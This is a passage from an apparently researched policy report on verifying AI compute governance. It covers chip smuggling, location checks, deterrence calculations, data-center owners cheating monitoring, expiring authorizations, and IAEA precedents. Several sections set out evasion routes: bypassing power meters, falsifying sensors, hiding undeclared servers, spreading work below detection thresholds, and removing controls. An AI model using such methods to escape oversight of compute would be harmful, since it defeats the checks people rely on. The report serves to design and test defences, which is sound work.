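Servers could also monitor each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly check whether nearby systems are still there, so a thief would have to move them all together. This would help if an employee stole ten servers from a large data center. It looks much less useful against the scheme alleged in the Supermicro case, where thousands of servers went to the same country and could have kept passing each other's checks.

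Inspectors can get around most of these problems by switching servers on. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers. If half the servers in a warehouse of that size were dummies, and an inspector picked ten at random and had their accelerators sign a number, the chance that all ten were real would be less than one in a thousand. The test works because a replica has no working accelerators, and the inspector needs only a laptop and a power socket. But the broker could move real servers in for the day, so inspectors should give little warning before a visit.

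### NVIDIA's fleet software

Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a deployed control of this kind. A small program on the server's main processor, called an agent, streams measurements to a cloud service, and NVIDIA can use attestation to confirm the identity and integrity of supported GPUs. The system also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

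NVIDIA originally described the software as opt-in and customer-installed, so a smuggler could avoid it by not installing it. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators) outside the United States. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the free tool monitors more than 100,000 data center GPUs, which is about 1% of the AI chips NVIDIA had shipped by late 2025. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that products are still there.

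The requirement could work quite well on companies that want to keep buying from NVIDIA. International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped its customers get approval. A front company may care less, because it can close after a few large orders and reopen under another name. It could also install the agent on a few real servers and claim the rest were awaiting installation. NVIDIA would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

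### Trackers hidden in shipments

A battery-powered tracker works at the stages where Fleet Intelligence does not. It does not need the owner's cooperation, and a broker who doesn't know about it has no reason to remove it. The US government was tracking chip shipments by August 2025, according to Reason (2025), a magazine critical of the export controls.

But a tracker only locates the object it is attached to. If the logistics company in the Supermicro case did discard the original packaging, a tracker in a box would have stayed in Southeast Asia. A tracker inside the server might have shown where it went next, until somebody found the tracker or its battery ran out. Even the tracker in the discarded box could have provided a useful lead if it had stopped at a warehouse instead of the expected data center.

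Trackers work best in investigations where the authorities already suspect someone. If every server had one, trackers would be common enough for brokers to learn where to find them.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would legally require location checks. It is now one of three export-control bills that may be added to the annual defense bill, though none is law yet. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach them, and that the combined text could appear within days.

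Faisal says the measure directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. Newsroom America's earlier *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, written statements by companies, or pings from the chips. Pings are the toughest option, since a GPU would have to signal its location when it came online.

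CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assessed inspections, inventory tools and several kinds of geolocation, and found that only pings and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. If the final rule accepts an inventory spreadsheet or a signed letter, a broker could satisfy it with the kind of false paperwork seen in the court cases.

The bill is also a detection measure. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. A server that reached Shenzhen would keep working. It could also stay offline or behind a firewall, so the authorities would need to treat a missing reply as a reason to investigate.

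The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately agreed they could meet the mandates. They never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when asked about it. Research cited by Transformer suggests that the necessary firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out.

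CSET expects the full system to be feasible but to have a "non-trivial cost." Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They recommend letting companies try different methods first. A single body would then be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and an independent, government-certified operator would run the landmarks.

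| | Fleet Intelligence | Hidden tracker | Pings under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who installs it | Customer | Seller or investigator | Chip designer, through firmware |
| What it locates | Servers running the agent, and newer accelerators through attestation | Whatever carries the tracker | The accelerator, if it signs the reply |
| When it works | When the server is on and connected | In transit, while the battery lasts | When the chip is on and connected |
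| How a smuggler could avoid it | Never install it | Find it or change the packaging | Stay offline or extract the key |

### Would a $50 million consignment still pay?

A profit-seeking middleman is deterred when p > (G − c) / (G + L), where p is the chance of being caught and penalized, G the gain, c the cost of getting around the control, and L the penalty. The Gatekeeper case provides real figures for some of these variables.

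The $50 million worth of chips that reached China would fill about 184 eight-accelerator servers at the H100's 2022 price. The amounts in the case do not reveal Hsu's profit, but with an assumed 20% markup, G is $10 million. According to the Dallas Express, Hao Global faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain. If gross gain means profit, L is $20 million. Replacing an unbound monitoring card costs about $2,025 per server, so c is $0.37 million for all 184 servers.

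| Situation | L | c | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays the full fine | $20 million | $0.37 million | 32% |
| The broker also values avoiding prison at $10 million | $30 million | $0.37 million | 24% |
| The broker pays the fine and loses $50 million of their own hardware | $70 million | $0.37 million | 12% |
| The company has no money and the hardware was the buyer's | $0 | $0.37 million | 96% |
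| The company pays the fine, and the accelerators are in destructive enclosures | $20 million | $7.1–9.1 million | 3–10% |

The last row uses the earlier estimate of eight repair fees per server and assumes that one removal attempt in ten destroys all the accelerators. At that cost, removal would consume most of a 20% markup, compared with less than 4% of the markup for an ordinary card.

A different markup would not change the first row much, because the fine grows with the profit. If the cost of removal is small, the required p stays at about one-third whether the markup is 10% or 100%. What a court counts as gain matters more. If it counted the full $50 million in payments, L would be $100 million, and the required p would be less than 9% for a broker who could pay that much.

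The actual chance of detection and penalty is probably too low to deter smuggling in most rows of this table. The four prosecutions cover roughly 5 to 17% of the estimated chips, and some of those defendants may never pay anything. A broker may also be caught only on the tenth consignment, after nine successful ones. The existing risk might just be enough to deter a US resident who had put their own money into the hardware, but it is nowhere near enough to deter a broker who works through a shell company with no assets.

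If a location check flagged 80% of diverted servers and investigators acted successfully on a quarter of the alarms, p would be 20%, below the 32% needed in the first row. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes the enforcement agency's budget as a fraction of the money involved in smuggling, so more alarms may not lead to many more arrests.

How quickly a verifier notices missing servers also matters. The alleged Supermicro diversions ran at about $170 million a week. At that rate, if a verifier took a month to notice, roughly $700 million worth of servers could already have been diverted.

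### Careless resellers may leave while brokers adapt

The best argument for adding cheap controls is that many diversions may depend on a reseller who prefers not to ask questions. Such a reseller earns too little on a sale to pay for forged location records, and using them would mean deliberately committing a crime rather than overlooking someone else's. If the buyer had to register every server and keep it reporting, the reseller might start checking customers or give up this part of the business. CSET also expects location checks to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, although Feldgoise told Tavenner that it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

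Honest resellers would also pay some of this cost. International Computer Concepts said new US licensing rules for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries already create extra work for customers who have passed proper screening. A badly designed control could put small, careful resellers out of business along with careless ones, while large brokers absorbed the expense.

Large brokers can also spread the cost of a reusable bypass over more servers. If it cost $1 million to find a way of making servers appear to be in Singapore, that would be about $5,400 per server for the 184 servers in the Gatekeeper example, but only $109 per server for 9,200 servers, which would be worth $2.5 billion at the same price. The broker might also sell the method to others.

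Cheap controls would probably drive some amateurs out of the trade and leave more of it to organized brokers. That could reduce the number of smuggled chips if brokers struggled to find enough willing resellers. It might instead only raise the price, which buyers who cannot get the chips legally may be willing to pay.

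## Data-center owners who cheat

A cheating data-center owner controls a site that the verifier knows about, formally agrees to monitoring, and secretly breaks the rules. This owner is easier to punish than a smuggler but has years of unsupervised access to the hardware.

Suppose the owner declares 10,000 eight-accelerator servers, promises not to train frontier models on them, and lets a verifier fit a monitoring device to each server. The owner could cheat in roughly four ways.

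| Strategy | What server-level devices might show | Independent check needed |
|---|---|---|
| Use undeclared servers | Nothing, unless those servers exchange traffic with monitored ones | Purchase records, site power and a search of the building |
| Disguise the workload | Power or traffic that does not fit the declared work | Re-running sampled jobs on hardware the owner does not control |
| Falsify what the sensors measure | Disagreement between different kinds of sensor | On-site inspection of meters, cables and seals |
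| Split the job across sites | Heavy traffic between sites, and a little unexplained time at each | One body that adds up the unexplained time everywhere |

The owner needs only one of these methods to work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick the method with the lowest chance of detection. If a verifier had a 95% chance of catching a disguised workload but only a 20% chance of finding undeclared servers, the overall chance of catching this owner would be about 20%.

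### Servers missing from the list

A data-center owner could declare 10,000 servers and run another 500 in a locked room. Even if every declared server kept perfect signed logs and a verifier checked every entry, the verifier would learn nothing about the 4,000 accelerators in the undeclared servers. The logs would be accurate but incomplete, and stronger signatures or more frequent reports from the declared servers would not fix that.

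Proving that something does not exist is much harder than proving that it does. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a partial solution. The supply of computing power is finite, so every accelerator that the verifier finds doing permitted work is one fewer that could be used to break the rules elsewhere. This works only if nobody is making accelerators in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider secret production of frontier chips infeasible today.

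Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has so far traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for, still enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

Inspectors can also look for the locked room. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities during construction for hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centers. Finding one would probably be harder in a finished building, where inspectors would have to compare the plans with the walls and follow the cables.

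### Disguised workloads

An owner can also run forbidden work on declared servers and call it something else. Classifiers that recognize training from power readings may catch this, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect them to struggle against a well-resourced state. Scher and Thiergart suggest that temporary access to the owner's code would help, because the verifier could then collect correctly labelled examples from the same machines.

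In compute accounting, the verifier looks for unexplained time instead, but this requires knowing how efficiently the owner's servers run. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly get about 50% of an accelerator's theoretical peak speed during training. If the verifier assumes 40% and the owner secretly reaches 50%, the declared work takes only 80% of the time the verifier expects. The owner can use the remaining 20% for undeclared work, which is equivalent to having 16,000 of the 80,000 accelerators free. Meta used 16,000 accelerators to train Llama 3.

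The verifier could assume 50% efficiency to be safe, but an honest owner who reached only 40% would then appear to be hiding a fifth of their computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such owners technical help to reach 50%.

A second method estimates the number of operations from the electricity that the accelerators use. This is difficult because the same amount of power can support different amounts of work, depending on the job. Baker and colleagues give a simplified example with two servers. The first can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and the second can do 200 of job A or 100 of job B. An owner could run B on the first server and A on the second, doing 400 operations, but claim to have run them the other way round and done only 200. The verifier can counter this by rejecting claims that put each job on the server that is worse at it, since an honest owner would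 have little reason to do that.

The third method compares each job's detailed power pattern with the one the verifier would expect. An owner might be able to run a declared job in fewer accelerator-hours without changing its pattern. Nobody seems to know how practical that is, and Baker and colleagues recommend finding out before anyone relies on the method.

### False sensor readings

The owner could change what the sensors measure instead of disguising the work. For example, a server might draw part of its power through a second cable that bypasses the meter, or from an unmetered backup generator. Baker and colleagues recommend inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and comparing the power readings with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

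Harack and colleagues propose overlapping sensors, each with its own root of trust. An owner who tampered with a server would have to falsify the power, temperature, sound and vibration readings in ways that agreed with each other. Cameras and accelerometers can also detect that someone has opened a rack, and can do so without revealing what the accelerators are computing, so an owner has less excuse to refuse them.

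More sensors also produce more false alarms. If each server had five sensors and each sensor had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, about 490 of the 10,000 servers would trigger at least one alarm a month. If the verifier investigated only when two sensors on the same server raised an alarm, the number would fall to about ten, provided the faults were independent. But a cheating owner would then need to falsify only four of the five sensors, because a single alarm would not trigger an investigation.

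Harack and colleagues also suggest having devices answer a random challenge every few seconds, which would leave little time to replace a device unnoticed, although failed hardware would miss some challenges too.

### Jobs split across sites

An owner with several data centers could split a large training run among them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together, so a rule that exempts small sites could leave a big loophole. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that training across several sites will become almost as efficient as training at one.

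An owner could also hide computing by spreading it across many monitored sites. Suppose the owner has 20 sites with 16,000 accelerators each, and the verifier ignores unexplained time below 5%. The owner could hide the equivalent of 800 accelerators at each site, which is not many, but 16,000 across all 20. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each part of the system well below the limit for the whole. Someone would also have to add up the unexplained time across all the owner's sites, including those held through other companies.

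Network traffic may be the best server-level signal, because accelerators that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while a model answering questions sends out relatively little text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference by limiting connections. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a slow link to everything else, so that it could answer users' questions but not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that such arrangements could make forbidden training about 100 times more expensive.

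Limiting network bandwidth is one of the more promising retrofits, since it mostly uses existing technology and the verifier does not need to see any code. But inspectors would have to check that nobody had added a faster cable, and new training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

### Checks from outside the servers

The verifier can compare the owner's declaration with the records of the companies that sold the servers. If the sellers delivered 10,500 and the owner declared 10,000, the owner has to account for the other 500. Smuggled servers would not appear in these records under the owner's name, but a data center also needs specialized equipment besides AI chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking with the suppliers of that equipment too. They also recommend financial audits, and note that forging the documents is harder when an employee might report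 it.

Measuring a site's electricity use is a useful check on large amounts of undeclared hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. If the owner's accelerators were H100s, the declared servers would draw about 80 megawatts, and the 500 servers in the locked room would add about 4 megawatts, or 5%. A verifier with an independent meter on the site's supply might notice that. Ten undeclared servers would add only 0.1%, which would be very hard to separate from ordinary variation. When Meta trained Llama 3, training speed alone varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day.

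Grid records can also help find a separate hidden site. But they cannot show what the site is used for, and cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw large, steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore focus more on cooling, the main feature that distinguishes a data center from other buildings in satellite images.

| Size of hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
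|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Like many commercial buildings, or a 12-meter container |

One satellite-image classifier detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but it did not test sites whose owners were trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if owners actively concealed their sites, nobody could rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

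*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a secret underwater data center for training on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but that an owner could hide a data center much more easily in an ordinary industrial building. Equipment could arrive in normal shipments, and nobody would be surprised to see workers coming and going.

Satellite images are less useful for finding extra servers at the declared site, since everyone already knows it is a data center. New chillers on the roof might be a clue, but an owner who built spare cooling from the start would not need to add any.

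Whistleblowing is the only one of these checks that could expose all four strategies. Many people work on a large AI model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the people who built and maintained the data centers. Electricians or equipment suppliers might know about a locked room even if none of the AI researchers did.

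To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues propose that the company regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last equally long, so managers could not tell who had reported something. Rewards may also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported $600 million in whistleblower awards in 2023.

This works best against cheating that needs many people. Altering ten servers might take only three loyal technicians, and a large training run may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

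### How many servers to inspect

Suppose the owner has altered 100 of the 10,000 declared servers, perhaps by fitting a cable that bypasses the meter. An inspector picks servers at random and never checks the same one twice. The chance that the first is unaltered is 9,900 in 10,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 9,899 in 9,999, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that n checks miss every altered server:

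P(miss) = (9,900 / 10,000) × (9,899 / 9,999) × … × (9,901 − n) / (10,001 − n)

After about 295 checks, the inspector has a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. If the owner has altered only ten, the inspector needs about 2,600 checks for the same chance. The table compares these figures with how long the altered servers would take to repeat Llama 3's 54-day training run, assuming they could divide the work perfectly.

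| Altered servers | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to repeat the Llama 3 run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 24 | 90 days |
| 100 | About 295 | 3 years |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 30 years |
| 1 | 9,500 | Almost 300 years |

These numbers are encouraging for rules about frontier training. An owner who wanted to finish such a run in three months would have to alter so many servers that an inspector could probably find one in a morning. But Harack and colleagues note that random checks do not protect a system that a single modified device could bypass.

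The calculation assumes that the inventory is complete. If the altered servers are in the locked room and not on the list, the inspector could check all 10,000 declared servers without finding any altered ones.

It also assumes that the inspector always recognizes an altered server. An inspector who recognizes only half of them needs about 590 checks instead of 295, or 5,200 instead of 2,600. If the inspector recognizes only one in five and the owner has altered ten servers, even checking all 10,000 gives only an 89% chance of catching at least one. Better training for inspectors may therefore help more than extra visits.

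The owner must not be able to repair the altered servers during the inspection either. At 20 minutes per server, ten inspectors could check 295 servers in about ten hours, but 2,600 would take them nearly 11 working days. The inspectors should therefore name each server only when they are ready to open it, and watch the others in the meantime.

### Do surprise inspections and seals deter this owner?

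There is a good case that the retrofits would deter these owners. Suppose the penalty for cheating is $500 million, but the authorities impose it on only half of the owners they catch, and the rest keep their gains. A single surprise check of 100 random servers has a 64% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered servers, so a cheating owner has a 32% chance of being penalized. Under the same deterrence condition as for smugglers, this would deter any job worth less than about $230 million to the owner, ignoring the cost of the alterations.

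If the job needed only ten altered servers, the same inspection would have about a 10% chance of finding one, and would deter only jobs worth less than about $25 million. But if inspectors checked 100 servers every month for a year, the chance of finding at least one of the ten would rise to about 70%.

Surprise inspections matter because an owner needs time to restore altered servers. If each one took 15 minutes, ten technicians would need about 30 hours to restore 1,200 servers, so an inspector who arrived within a few hours would still find most of them altered. Seals slow the owner down further, since someone also has to repair or replace each seal.

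The main objection is that an owner can stop a forbidden workload much faster than they can replace hardware. An owner who disguised the work without altering any servers could stop it while inspectors were still signing in at the gate. The inspectors would then find 10,000 normal servers and would need logs or re-runs to discover what those servers had been doing an hour earlier.

Owners also have legitimate reasons to slow inspectors down. A data center may contain customers' data and valuable trade secrets, so its owner will probably insist on escorts, as nuclear facilities do. Frequent repairs give a cheating owner a plausible explanation for a broken seal, and many seals take only minutes to defeat.

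This argument is hard to settle without testing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends red-teaming exercises, in which people play the cheating owner and try to get around the rules. Surprise inspections would probably deter a company from secretly training a frontier model on altered servers, because it would have to alter many servers and would have a lot to lose. They seem much less likely to deter small jobs or work that leaves the hardware unchanged.

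An inspection may also turn up suspicious but inconclusive evidence, such as a broken seal with no repair record. If the only possible response is a $500 million penalty, the verifier may be reluctant to act. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation and escalating to focused investigations, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary pause of the cluster and partial penalties. The verifier would then be more likely to respond to weak evidence, although an owner might use the early steps to stall.

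### When the owner ejects the inspectors

If the owner throws the inspectors out, the breach is open, and random checks and seals no longer matter. An owner might instead keep delaying visits without formally refusing them. Baker and colleagues note that the rules can make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, as nuclear agreements do, so the verifier would not have to prove what was happening inside the data center.

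The verifier would still have the inventory and could use it to estimate how quickly others would need to act. With perfect scaling, 80,000 H100s could repeat the Llama 3 training run in about 11 days. A six-month court case would be much too slow to prevent that, although it might still lead to the owner's punishment.

Cutting off the electricity would be faster. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort when monitoring fails, and point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. A cheating owner would refuse, so the government would have to order the utility to disconnect the site. Even then, an owner with generators and 11 days of fuel could keep the site running.

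A binding could limit the owner's time without anyone entering the building. If the accelerators needed a new licence every week, they would stop before the owner had completed more than about 65% of the run, unless someone broke the binding. To prevent the owner from collecting licences in advance, Harack and colleagues suggest tying each renewal to a fresh challenge that the hardware must answer.

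Most private owners would still have good reason not to try this. The accelerators in 10,000 servers would cost about $2.7 billion at the H100's 2022 price, and a government could seize them, fine the company and stop it from buying more. These threats work only if the government is willing to act against the owner, so they largely disappear if the government itself ejects the inspectors.

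## States that seize data centers

Local police are unlikely to stop a government that seizes a data center, and the government may also control the courts, the border and the power station. Outsiders cannot count on anyone in the country to enforce an agreement. A server-level control would have to make the servers less useful to the government or give other countries time to respond.

### Nationalization, capture and coercion

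In an open nationalization, a host government takes over a foreign company's campus in peacetime. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that AI investors pay too little attention to the risk that host states will change the rules once the money is spent and the asset can't be moved. Outright seizure is the extreme form of that risk. The host gets the chips in good condition, and if the staff stay, it may also get a data center that keeps running.

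An army that captures a data center campus in wartime may find it without electricity, cooling or technicians, so its best option might be to unplug the servers and ship them home. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that thieves could move standalone chips such as the H100 much more easily than the Cerebras WSE-3, a far larger processor. An enemy might also prefer to destroy the campus, in which case a control that disables the servers would not deter it. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East.

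A host state could instead secretly coerce the operator, through threats or legal powers, into copying a model or running a forbidden job while sending its usual reports. Brookings points out that governments may have lawful powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. The weights are probably the most attractive target, since a one-terabyte model would take only 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit link. Yusuf Mahmood, a RAND researcher, told Transformer that companies should expect weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad.

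| | Open nationalization | Wartime capture | Secret coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, in working order | Yes, if they survive the fighting | No, the operator keeps them |
| Model weights | If the staff help or the weights are unencrypted | If the weights are unencrypted | Yes, and nobody may notice |
| Continued computation | Yes, if the site can run without foreign help | Only after restoring power, cooling and staff | Yes, in amounts small enough to hide |
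| When outsiders find out | Almost at once | Almost at once | Perhaps never |

### Permission that expires

An expiring authorization is a signed permission that a server needs at regular intervals. If a new one does not arrive, a control in the server cuts its power or its network connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* explains that requiring permission is better than relying on an "off" signal, because nobody can reliably send a signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in an unknown place. A state that seizes a data center and cuts its cables to block a shutdown command also blocks the next permission, so the control still activates.

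*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sketches a version that could ideally reach already-sold chips through a firmware update within a year. Each accelerator would record how much work it had done and halt when it reached the limit in its licence. An off-die version could do something similar on the BMC:

1. The BMC generates a random number and sends it, with its own identity, to an authorizer abroad.
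2. The authorizer checks that the data center is still in the right hands.
3. If it is, the authorizer signs a message containing the random number, the BMC's identity and an allowance, such as 168 hours of running time.
4. The BMC checks the signature and the number. An old permission fails because it contains the wrong number.
5. The BMC counts down the hours. It needs a counter that the captor cannot reset, so the 2024 design counts clock cycles, and its designers suggest comparing several clocks to detect tampering.
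6. If the count reaches zero, the BMC cuts the server's power.

A licence could instead allow a certain amount of work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. A BMC cannot count an accelerator's operations, so a server-level licence would probably have to limit time or energy instead.

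A DPU could run the same check and block traffic, which would stop a large training run. But each server could still run any model that fits in its own accelerators' memory, if the captor could get requests in through another port.

Shorter permissions leave a captor with less computing time but make honest data centers more vulnerable to outages at the authorizer. If the BMC renews a seven-day permission every day, a captor has between six and seven days left when it seizes the data center. With 100,000 accelerators, seven days is 16.8 million accelerator-hours, or about 80% of what Meta used to train Llama 3. A one-day permission would reduce that to about 12%. But if the authorizer then went offline for a day, every honest data center it served would shut down, and an enemy could take a campus offline by attacking the authorizer rather than the campus itself.

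Expiry does almost nothing against secret coercion, because the authorizer sees no reason to stop renewing. The authorizer could give the operator's staff a duress code that looks like a normal request but prevents the next renewal. This might work once, against a host state that had not heard of the code.

### Shutdown, erasure and destruction

| Measure | What sets it off | What the captor loses | How the captor could avoid it |
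|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring authorization | No new permission arrives | Computation, until technicians remove the control | Replace the control |
| Remote shutdown | A command from abroad | Computation, within seconds | Disconnect the site first |
| Erasing keys | A command, an expiry or a broken seal | Encrypted weights and data, permanently | Copy the weights beforehand |
| Physical destruction | A command, an expiry or a broken seal | The accelerators | Disable the trigger |

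Remote shutdown is faster than waiting for permissions to expire but easier to block, so it makes sense to have both. An operator who sees soldiers at the gate could shut down the site immediately. If the soldiers had already cut the network cables, the permissions would still expire.

Erasing keys is probably the best of these measures for protecting weights. The drives hold only an encrypted copy, and the control holds the key. Deleting a 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second, whereas overwriting terabytes of weights could take hours. Cutting the power then clears the decrypted copy from the accelerators' memory. A developer with another copy elsewhere can recover from a false alarm fairly easily. But the captor still has the chips, and a coerced operator can copy the weights while the model is running normally.

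Only destroying the chips would permanently deny them to a state that seizes a data center. But a false alarm across a campus of 100,000 H100s would destroy $3.4 billion worth of chips at 2022 prices. Few host countries would welcome equipment that a foreign government could use to destroy their citizens' property. The equipment would also give an enemy an easy way to destroy the campus.

The closest reported precedent comes from chip manufacturing. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and its Dutch supplier ASML can disable the world's most sophisticated chip-making machines if China invades Taiwan. According to the Bangkok Post, ASML reassured the Dutch government about this ability when asked, and the Netherlands has run simulations.

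That is decent evidence that a supplier and its government take remote disabling seriously. It is much weaker evidence that the mechanism would withstand a captor with good engineers and plenty of time, because the reports do not explain how it works and no invasion has tested it. The machines also depend on people far more than AI servers do. Evertiq's *ASML* notes that each costs over €200 million and would stop working without a large team of technicians.

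### How long removal would take

Unless something binds the accelerators to the control, the captor can simply take the control out. The time this takes depends on the number of servers N, the hours of labor per server h, the number of technicians w and the length of their working day s:

T = Nh / (ws)

A campus with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-accelerator servers. If each server takes two hours, the work takes 25,000 hours in total. Two hundred technicians working ten hours a day would finish in 12.5 days. These assumptions are illustrative, and changing them changes the result a lot.

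| Changed assumption | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 days |
| 15 minutes per server, as for an unbound card | 1.6 days |
| 8 hours per server, as for a sealed enclosure | 50 days |
| 50 technicians | 50 days |
| 1,000 technicians | 2.5 days |
| One control for each 72-accelerator rack | 1.4 days |
| 30 days to work out a method first | 42.5 days |

Even 12.5 days overstates the delay, because the captor can use each server as soon as it is ready. The technicians would free 8,000 accelerators a day, so after two days the captor would have 16,000, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Over the whole period, the captor would lose the equivalent of 6.25 days of the full campus's computing.

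With perfect scaling, 100,000 H100s could repeat the Llama 3 training run in about 8.6 days. A state that seized them, started training on the first freed servers, and added the rest as they became available would finish in about 14.9 days.

A host that planned a nationalization could also do much of the work in advance by buying a few servers of the same type, practicing on them and ordering replacement parts. This would remove the 30 days in the last row. An invading army would find this harder, although a state that expected to capture a particular campus might prepare the same way.

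A delay of about two weeks might give enough time to negotiate the site's return or respond militarily. It could also matter in a short war if the captor wanted the computing power for the war itself. It matters much less if the captor wants to keep the chips, because 12.5 days is less than 1% of the 3.9 years for which a leading chip typically remains useful for frontier training.

### What happened when states removed nuclear monitors

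Twice, a state has removed International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) equipment of this general kind. The agency's seals and cameras were meant to give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. They were not meant to physically stop anyone.

North Korea took less than three weeks to end IAEA monitoring, from its first request to the inspectors' departure. Inspectors had been there continuously since 1994 to monitor a freeze on several facilities. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korea asked the agency on December 12, 2002 to remove its seals and cameras, and threatened to act alone otherwise. The agency asked for technical talks, but on December 21 North Korea cut most of the seals at a small reactor. The next day it cut those on a pond holding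 over 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained a significant amount of plutonium. By December 24 it had also interfered with the monitoring at its fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.

The inspectors saw much of this happen. North Korean officials covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, according to the IAEA, but the inspectors recovered the tapes and video cards from all 15 cameras. North Korea then told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to fly out on December 31.

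The agency therefore learned exactly which facilities North Korea was reopening, and had nine days' warning before the first seals were cut. But it lost the ability to verify that nobody was diverting the material. It had never been able to confirm that North Korea's original declaration was complete, and doing so now became even harder. The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the expulsion "a dangerous precedent" in a statement from the IAEA (2002). North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

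Iran cut back monitoring more slowly and less completely. In February 2021, it stopped following the voluntary monitoring measures in its 2015 nuclear deal. It let the extra cameras keep running but kept their data in Iran under seal, and the agency would see the data only if the deal resumed. An incident at a centrifuge workshop that June damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data.

In June 2022, Iran told the IAEA that it was removing the extra equipment, including 27 cameras. The removal came just after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing Iran. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) estimated that inspectors might still be able to check Iran's declarations if they could reinstall the equipment within three to four weeks. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that a longer gap would be a "fatal blow" to restoring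 the deal, the Arms Control Association reported. About 40 cameras required by a separate agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

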